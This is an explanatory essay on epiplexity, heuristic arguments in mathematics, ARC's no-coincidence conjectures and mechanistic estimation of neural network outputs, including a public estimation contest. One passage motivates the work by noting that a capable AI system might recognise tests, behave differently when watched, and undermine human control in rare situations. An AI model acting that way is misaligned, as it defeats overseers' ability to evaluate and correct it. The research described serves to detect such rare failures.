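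Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate adds up how far the prediction error during training exceeds its final level. This estimate is low if the network learns nothing or learns everything at once, and high if it keeps improving for a long time. A more rigorous method usually gives estimates several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly.

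They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, and the models quickly learned to predict them perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, and the output had maximal time-bounded entropy but no epiplexity. Rule 54 mixes order and disorder, and the models kept improving slowly, which gave high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

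In another experiment, models had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30 with some of the 32 starting cells hidden. When h cells were hidden, their error eventually fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. The models seemed to be trying all 2^h possible starting rows, which the program that generated the data did not need to do.

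More computing power can also make data look simpler. With a small compute budget, the models that did best on rule 54 learned the shapes that emerge and how they collide. Above a certain budget, models that worked through the steps one at a time suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply because the rule is short.

For chess games, epiplexity was higher when the final position came before the moves, since the model then had to infer how the game got there. After further training, models that had learned from this order solved chess puzzles as well as models that had seen the moves first, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among text, chess games and small images, compared using models of up to 160 million parameters, text had the most epiplexity and images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail.

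Finzi and colleagues caution that what a model learns from data with high epiplexity may not be useful for a particular task. Epiplexity also describes data rather than the quality of a reasoner, but it suggests a benchmark for reasoners. We could compare a reasoner with time limit T to the best program that meets the same limit, but no one knows how to find that program for realistic data.

### Should the ideal still count?

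Philosophers disagree about whether limited reasoners need a standard of their own. According to Lopez-Wild, Jennifer Carr defended the ideal standard in 2022 by arguing that theories of bounded rationality treat only some limitations as excuses. Under these theories, failing to memorise a million data points is excusable, but implicit bias and delusional reasoning are not. Carr thinks only convention separates the two kinds of limitation, whereas the ideal standard applies equally to everyone.

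David Thorstad replied in 2024 that the relevant limits are those of a reasoner's fixed cognitive architecture. These include the capacity of working memory, for example, but not which beliefs are in it. Thorstad also argues that nobody is irrational for failing to do the impossible, and accepts that rationality therefore varies from person to person. His reply answers the charge that the choice of limits is arbitrary, but it may excuse too much, because some biases could be as fixed as the size of working memory.

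Carr and Thorstad disagree less about practice than this suggests. In the bridge example, logic determines the correct result of the load calculation, but whether the calculation is worth doing depends on the engineer's limits. Advice to the engineer has to take both into account.

Lopez-Wild proposes a middle position, computable Bayesianism, which requires only that some program could compute the agent's probabilities, with no limit on time or memory. The same standard then applies to every person and machine, and it still rules out some demands as impossible. One such demand is to assign probabilities to a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to win. Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute these probabilities, though some philosophers accept them as rational. Suppose a program reads an endless description of a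 set of numbers and must give the probability that the winner is in the set, to within 1/4. It has to answer after reading only part of the description, when it may know only that the set contains the numbers from 1 to m. The right answer is 0 if the set has no other members and 1 if it contains every whole number, and no answer is within 1/4 of both.

This standard is general, but it permits too many demands to help with most of the problems that limited reasoners face. Going through 2^100 cases one by one is computable, so computable Bayesianism can still require it of someone who has only an afternoon. The standard does rule out some demands beyond those involving exotic lotteries. No program can compute a coherent distribution over all the sentences of arithmetic, so by Lopez-Wild's principle that nobody is obliged to do what no program could do, no real reasoner can be required to be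 fully coherent about arithmetic.

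## When can a plausible argument stand in for a proof?

Mathematicians sometimes call an unproved conjecture almost certainly true, and they can often give an argument for it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe the reasoning behind many of these arguments and ask whether a program could evaluate them. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI.

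Apart from ordinary deduction, the arguments rely only on a presumption of independence. When we know nothing about how A and B are related, we estimate the probability that both are true by multiplying their individual probabilities. If someone later points out a relation, we revise the estimate.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs, and in 2022 nobody had a proof. But we can estimate how many there are below a million:

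1. A number near n is prime with a probability of about 1/ln n.
2. Presume that "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" are independent. Both are then true with a probability of about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up over all n below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.
3. Notice that if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too. Both are odd half the time, when independence would make it a quarter, so double the estimate.
4. Notice that n and n + 2 both avoid being multiples of 3 a third of the time, when independence would make it 4/9. Multiply by 3/4.
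5. Do the same for 5, 7 and every larger prime. Together with the first two, these corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, which gives about 8,250 pairs.

The true count is 8,169. The first estimate was 24% too low, and the corrected one is 1% too high.

The expected number of twin prime pairs up to n grows without limit as n grows. If we assume that different pairs are independent, the twin prime conjecture has a probability of 1. This probability accounts for chance but not for a relation that everyone has overlooked. The same argument would give a probability of 1 to the statement "there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 1 is prime". That statement is false because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

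### Sums of powers

Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Suppose we didn't know this and wanted to estimate the number of solutions for cubes. If b is no larger than a, then a³ + b³ lies between a³ and 2a³, a range of a³ numbers. For each value of a, there are a sums of this form, and the range contains about 0.26a cubes. If the sums and cubes are independent, the expected number of matches is a × 0.26a / a³, or 0.26/a. Adding this up over all a gives a total that grows very slowly but without limit, so a solution should exist with probability 1.

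For fourth powers the expected number of matches is only about 0.19/a², and Christiano and colleagues put the chance of any solution at 2.8%. They then revise it:

- Checking a = 6 directly turns up no solution, which lowers the estimate to 2.3%.
- Multiplying a solution through by any number gives another solution, so only those without a common factor count as new. The estimate falls to 1.4%.
- Sums and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%.
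- Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

Checking more small cases soon brings the estimate below 0.01%.

For cubes, the estimate predicts about three solutions with *a* up to a million, but there are none. That had a 5% chance of happening by luck. The real reason is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

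The same method predicts that three fourth powers add up to a fourth power infinitely often, though the solutions are spread very thinly. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that this never happens, but Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Nothing in the first calculation shows that the method can be trusted for fourth powers but not for cubes.

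Independence is especially useful in systems with many variables. Describing 15 balls on a pool table takes 60 numbers, two for each ball's position and two for its velocity. If we treat the balls as independent, we only need to track the probabilities for one ball's four numbers. The calculation would take no longer for 10^20 gas molecules. It misses some rare cases, though. If every ball starts moving almost exactly parallel to the line across the middle of the table, they can all stay on one side for a long time.

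### What a heuristic estimator has to do

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and decides whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Write G(Y | Π) for its estimate of Y given the arguments Π. They ask that:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant, and the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
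- If an argument proves that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate given that argument is at least 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant or repeated arguments make no difference, and neither does their order.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator that meets all of these conditions. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. This estimator gives 1/2 to each of the four possible combinations, so the estimates add up to 2. They should add up to 1, because exactly one combination is correct.

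Assuming independence whenever a correlation is unknown also fails. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation is 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but unknown between X and Z. If we set the unknown correlation to 0, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. A better guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues' own method, cumulant propagation, meets every condition except respect for proofs, because it can also give a square a negative average. They could fix this for pairs of variables, but for relations among larger groups they knew of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown.

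Neither logical inductors nor sampling can fill the gap. A logical inductor would learn to give weight to arguments like the one about twin primes after many of them had succeeded, but it would not identify a good one without that record. Sampling is very slow for rare events, whose probabilities an argument from the structure of the problem may estimate quickly.

### Unpredictable errors

By the law of iterated expectations, our present estimate equals the expected value of our future estimate. If we expect to raise an estimate tomorrow, we should raise it now. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* proposes a similar rule for heuristic estimators, the principle of unpredictable errors, under which an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors.

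Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. Before calculating any of them, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. At this point, the expected value of the next estimate should also be 90.5. The sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states this as a formula. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

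G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator could meet this condition trivially by checking whether the question is about one of its own later estimates and, if so, repeating its current one. The formula also gives little guidance on how to estimate anything else, because it concerns only the estimator's predictions of its own output.

ARC therefore tried requiring the errors to average out over a range of real problems. For a chosen predictor X, the average of error × X must be zero, so that X could not have been used to improve the estimates. Linear regression achieves this, but finding the weight for each predictor can be NP-hard, even when there are only two predictors and each is easy to calculate.

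The condition can also force strange answers. The permanent of a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Suppose we estimate it from the row sums, the column sums and the total. If the entries are independent draws from a standard bell curve, regression gives

0.4 × [(a + b)(c + d) + (a + c)(b + d)] − 0.05 × (a + b + c + d)².

For a table with a single 1 and three 0s, this is −0.05, but a table with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. A natural way to combine the same information by multiplying and dividing avoids negative answers for such tables but fails the averaging condition. ARC gave up on this version of the principle and left open how to formalise it.

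### Cherry-picked arguments

Unlike a valid proof, a valid heuristic argument can lead us away from the truth. Suppose we want the sum of 10,000 numbers, each 1 or −1 in no apparent pattern. Our first estimate is 0, and the true sum is probably within 200 of that. Each number we calculate moves the estimate by 1. Someone who shows us only the 1s can therefore push the estimate to about 5,000 without saying anything false.

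Someone who chooses which terms of an infinite sum to show us may be able to push our estimate as high as they like, however many terms we have already seen. For example, if the signs in ±1 ± 1/2^(2/3) ± 1/3^(2/3) ± … are random, the sum is almost certainly finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so showing us only those terms can raise our estimate without limit.

An estimate can still be misleading when both sides present arguments. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar sum in which a third of the terms have numerator 2 and the rest have numerator −1. Two debaters take turns, one revealing positive terms and the other negative ones. Each positive term has more effect, so the estimate rises without limit. Christiano and colleagues also describe a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but whose estimate can be made to swing between those two values forever.

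To avoid being misled by selectively presented arguments, a reasoner has to consider how they were chosen. If an advocate searched hard and found only a weak argument, that is evidence for the other side. A heuristic estimator, as defined, receives the arguments but no information about where they came from. Christiano and colleagues think its estimates are still reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead, and they hope that only badly behaved quantities cause serious trouble. They accept that the same problem in ordinary quantities would call the whole project into question.

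### Do coincidences have reasons?

Presuming independence works badly if mathematics is full of coincidences that no argument can explain. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the no-coincidence principle, set out in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. By this principle, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, there should be some explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

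In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those leaving 1. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation. Primes and their powers, suitably weighted, should be split evenly between the two remainders. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so to balance the squares, more of the primes themselves must leave 3.

Milder coincidences can happen without a reason. Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck.

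In 2025 Eric Neyman turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map strings of bits to strings of the same length so that no two inputs give the same output. The conjecture concerns whether a circuit on 3n bits has the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Under a random one-to-one mapping, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too, so we expect about 1,024 cases. The chance of none is about e^−1024, or less than 1 in 10^444. Yet some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten ones.

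The conjecture is that some fast program can check short explanations of this property. The program receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some short piece of advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof because the program may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. If the program were allowed no mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

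An earlier version of the conjecture used the property "this circuit always outputs 1", but a program could check that well enough by trying a few inputs, without needing an explanation. Finding a counterexample to the new property by trial and error takes about 2^n tries.

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to prove that every fast program fails, either by missing some circuit with the property or by accepting more than 1% of random ones. Finding a circuit that one program misses isn't enough, because a better program might exist. Neyman notes that a refutation would not have to produce any particular circuit. Neyman also reports that in ARC's experiments, small circuits built to have the property had an obvious structure that explained it. This is weak evidence, because a small circuit has little room for structure that is hard to find. A proof of the conjecture may be impossible,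 because it would have to show that no circuit has the property by chance.

### Random neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for a version of the conjecture that is closer to real AI systems. They ask when a neural network with random weights behaves like a random function, so that its outputs for different inputs are almost independent. For this to happen in very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the activation function (the fixed function each neuron applies to its input) must be nonlinear and have an average of zero over a standard bell curve.

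ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0, fails this test because its average is about 0.4. If two inputs have a correlation of 0, their correlation rises to 0.32 after one such layer and 0.49 after two, and approaches 1 as more layers follow. If we subtract 0.4 from the function, a correlation of 0.5 instead falls to 0.43, then 0.36, and eventually towards 0. Tanh, an S-shaped curve centred on zero, also passes the test. The proof relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width. For a given depth, the network may have to be exponentially wide for the remaining dependence to be as small as it is in random reversible circuits.

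Dunbar and Aaronson then state a conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. There are 2^n such inputs, and each has a chance of about 1/2^n of giving an all-negative output. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that no input gives one is about 1/e, or 37%, so the property would not be rare. No program could then accept every network with the property and still reject 99% of random networks. The conjecture therefore seems to need a rarer property, such as that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative.

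The two authors take no position on whether the conjecture is true. If the original version for circuits is true, they would count it as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and the two authors would expect to find some inside AI models.

### The Liouville function

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published in June 2026, uses a problem about prime factors to show how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. The Liouville function λ(i) is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) for i from 1 to N = 2^30, which is about a billion.

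Suppose we calculate λ for 1,000 of these numbers and the results add up to 40. In sampling, we assume that the other numbers are similar, so we estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. In the mechanistic approach, we assume that λ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and that its values are unrelated. The expected total for the remaining numbers is then still 0, so our estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses, the true average is typically about 1/√N, or 0.00003, above or below 0. The sampling estimate's error is then over 1,000 times larger than the mechanistic estimate's.

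The first presumption, that λ averages out to zero in the long run, has been a theorem for over a century. The post says that the second, independence, was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is itself unproved, and it would not imply independence. It is equivalent to the statement that, for every ε above 0, λ(1) + … + λ(N) grows no faster than N^(1/2 + ε). If the hypothesis is true, the average shrinks almost as fast as it would for coin tosses. This would support an estimate near zero when N is large, but it would not by itself give a definite error limit for N = 2^30.

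A small sum is possible without independence. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … has a sum that never exceeds 1, yet each term determines the next. Whether neighbouring values of λ are related is a separate question. Sarvadaman Chowla conjectured that products such as λ(i) × λ(i + 1) also average out to zero, and the Riemann hypothesis does not settle this. Some values of λ are certainly related, since doubling a number adds one prime factor and so λ(2i) = −λ(i). Independence is therefore at best an approximation, and the new proof justifies one consequence of assuming it.

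### Three famous conjectures in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was a success for this kind of reasoning. If the values of λ were coin tosses, their sum would almost certainly stay within the limit the hypothesis requires, so presuming independence predicts that the hypothesis is true. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues described a generalised version as unproved but heuristically supported. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved both versions in November 2026. The first press reports called the proof unconfirmed, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checks. That August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, so a failed search for a proof was little evidence against it.

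Mathematicians were already using the Riemann hypothesis carefully without a proof, by stating it as an assumption. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that they had proved a large body of results on that condition. Those results are now theorems. The proof is much less readable than the heuristic argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released only the computer-checkable code.

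The other two conjectures turned out to be false. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved this in May and that nine outside mathematicians verified the result. The Jacobian conjecture states that every polynomial map that stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere has a polynomial inverse. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved this in three or more dimensions. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) notes that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

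The presumption of independence describes typical cases, which may be why it does little to guard against error here. The twin prime conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are about one fixed sequence of numbers, whereas the two false conjectures state that no arrangement of points does better than a certain limit and that no map breaks a certain rule. A specially constructed exception can refute such a claim even if almost every case obeys it.

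It is hard to judge fairly how surprised mathematicians should be without probabilities written down in advance. The only figure in the coverage came after the proof. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as "98 or 99 percent certain" that Alpöge's proof was right, but we can't infer from that how likely he had thought the hypothesis was beforehand.

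Three famous problems are also a poor sample. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory at random, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn that without a formal standard they may have been too easily convinced. A better test would be to record a heuristic probability for each conjecture now and compare it with the answer later. The answers may come soon, since Engadget reports that OpenAI posted solutions to hundreds of unsolved problems in October alone.

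## Can a neural network's behaviour be worked out from its weights?

A neural network is a good test for heuristic estimation because anyone who has the weights knows every number the network uses, so uncertainty about its average behaviour is logical. But there are usually far too many weights and possible inputs to reason about exactly. A network that reads only 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible inputs.

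Working out a network's behaviour from its weights matters in practice because of rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the example of whether a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on a huge number of inputs may not answer this, because the system may recognise the tests and behave differently. The alternatives are to prove something about the network or to estimate its behaviour from the weights.

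Most of the work so far concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest common kind of network. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each sum. The width is the number of sums in each layer. An MLP with width 256 and four hidden layers has 327,680 weights.

### Proved bounds

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to pick the largest of k numbers. They then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares these proofs. The longest one checks every possible input and gives the tightest bound. The shortest shows only that the network is at least 0% accurate, which is true of any network. Proofs in between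 use facts about how the network works to get a better bound for the same length, so understanding the network can replace some of the computation.

ARC supported this work but doubts that such guarantees will ever cover large networks. A proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might interact, including ways irrelevant to the task. Suppose there are 1,000 such interactions, and each shifts the output up or down by 0.01. If the shifts are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof that can't rule out all of them going in the same direction must allow for a total of 10.

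It is often impossible in practice to prove that two quantities are unrelated. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up 10% of the digits of pi, although every count so far is consistent with this. The same difficulty arises on a small scale in neural networks. In one image network, a neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. To guarantee how the later neuron behaves, one would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal.

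In a heuristic explanation of the same transformer, Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, estimated the incidental effects instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But unlike a proved lower bound, an estimate can be too high, so it cannot guarantee a minimum accuracy.

### Surprise accounting

Shorter proofs and tighter bounds show that someone understands a network better. Heuristic explanations need a similar measure, and ARC proposes to count bits:

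total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first part counts the facts the explanation must include, with one bit for each yes/no fact. The remaining surprise is log2(1/p), where p is the probability of the behaviour given those facts.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes/no inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

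| Facts pointed out so far | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 TRUE results now carries only log2(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to about 78%. This removes 15.1 bits of surprise, but the pattern takes 15 bits to describe. Adding the pattern of AND and OR gates shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half is therefore TRUE for every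 input, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

The full explanation is a proof and the earlier ones are not, but the method scores them all on the same scale. It also suggests stopping when the total is about equal to the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a table of those facts may be the best explanation available.

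Counting is easy here because each fact is a choice between two options. In a large network, the length of an explanation will depend on the language used to write it, and a poorly chosen language could make a simple mechanism look complicated.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as Monte Carlo sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling works well for typical behaviour but usually misses very rare events.

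Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by running the whole system would take roughly 10^18 samples, while estimating the conditions separately would take about 3 million in total. The result would be rough, since each condition would occur about once in its million samples. It would also depend heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, a catastrophe would be a trillion times more likely.

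ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that structure can always help in this way, or at least never leave us worse off than sampling. For every network design, there should be an estimator that takes the weights, a short explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε. The explanation can be at most about as long as the list of weights. The estimator must meet three conditions:

1. It takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times.
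2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the average squared error of 1/ε² random samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

Nothing so far prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer. ARC's full version therefore divides the network's input into two parts. Someone picks the first part at random, and the estimator has to find the average output over all values of the second. The accuracy condition applies on average over the choice of the first part. A short explanation cannot contain a separate answer for every possible first part.

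An example shows how a mechanistic estimator might keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 yes/no inputs outputs 1 about 49% of the time, when a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. It is too large to be chance, so by the no-coincidence principle there should be a reason for it. Perhaps only the first ten inputs affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can identify the inputs that matter, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 cases. If it has time to check only 512, it can do only a little better than sampling, which is why the conjecture requires only that the estimator match sampling.

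ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, as in the Liouville example, a mechanistic estimate must not rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. A definition can't simply ban random numbers, because they may be used to select which parts of a network to examine.

Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, so only the third condition, which is undefined, makes the conjecture new. Nobody can therefore prove or refute the conjecture as it stands. ARC replies that its researchers have clear enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. The conjecture has also led them to problems that don't depend on the definition, since anyone can check whether a particular program beats sampling on a particular kind of network.

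### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method for such problems is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. It carries a summary of a probability distribution through the network one layer at a time without running the network on any input.

The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for Gaussian distributions, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

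Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the method to networks with random weights and independent standard Gaussian inputs:

1. Start with the inputs. Their averages are 0, their variances are 1 and all their other cumulants are 0.
2. Calculate the cumulants of each layer's weighted sums. These follow exactly from the cumulants of the numbers being added.
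3. Approximate the activation function by a polynomial that fits it well where the sums usually lie. Use this to estimate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs, up to some chosen order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then report the average of the final output.

A tiny network shows where the errors come from. The inputs are x and y, and the first layer applies ReLU to x + y and to x − y. Both sums are Gaussian with variance 2, so each neuron has an average of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682. The next layer subtracts one neuron from the other and applies ReLU again. This difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.363. If it were Gaussian, the average output would be 0.466, but the true value is 0.399. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.442. (The third-order one is zero here by symmetry.)

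The error is large because the difference involves only two neurons. A sum of many weakly related quantities is much closer to Gaussian. With 256 independent neurons, half added and half subtracted, the Gaussian assumption would cause an error of only about 0.04%. The method therefore works best on wide networks.

Tracking higher-order cumulants is more accurate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order and 4.3 billion fourth-order, counting repeats. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store cumulants of the highest order they track, K. For a network of width n, this cuts the running time by a factor of about n when K is at least 3.

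They also had to treat single neurons differently from groups. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so terms containing high powers of it become negligible in wide networks. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with width, so ignoring the corresponding terms causes an error that widening the network doesn't remove. When the researchers removed their two corrections for this, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider. With the corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K.

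### Results for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach the same error, because it needs about 1/ε² runs, each with about n² multiplications per layer. With a width of 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the algorithm takes about 10^9 steps and sampling takes about 10^12, ignoring constant factors.

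The theorem requires polynomial activation functions, independent Gaussian weights and ε² of order at most 1/n². It concerns the average error over random networks, so the error on a particular network can be larger.

The experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial, and gave similar results. At width 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, in some four-layer cases the method matched sampling's accuracy with under 1/100 of the operations. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once the researchers tracked fourth-order cumulants.

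To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often the input to a neuron in the fourth layer exceeds 3. They gave the method about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. For events that rare, sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than guessing zero. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to close to one in 57 million.

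These rare events are convenient because they lie in the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution. A dangerous behaviour that training has built into a network may not resemble the tail of any distribution, so these events are weak evidence about such behaviour.

The estimates can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between them, without running either on sample inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The hope is that such training could make a network avoid a disaster that never appears among its training examples.

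Depth is the method's main weakness on random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers of width n the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, so adding layers offsets the benefit of width. They don't know how to match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the required accuracy is very high. The method's advantage is also measured in counted operations, not running time. It often takes longer to run than sampling, which ARC attributes to not having seriously tried to optimise the code.

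### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts online contests, invited the public to improve on these methods. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates the average output of every neuron. Entries are ranked by their mean squared error on the final layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget they use, with lower scores being better. The share has a minimum value so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little compute.

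The rules allow any method, including sampling. ARC announced that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. After a warm-up round with eight layers, the contest had two phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to entries | August 2026 | 17 October 2026 |
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Budget (operations per network) | 2.7 × 10^11 | 2.2 × 10^12 |
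| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Either budget would pay for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the leading methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of improved sampling. Many of them spread their inputs evenly over all directions instead of drawing them independently, paired each input with its mirror image so that some errors cancelled, and skipped neurons whose output was almost always zero. These methods use the weights to save work, but they still rely on the chosen inputs being representative of the rest, so they are not mechanistic in ARC's sense.

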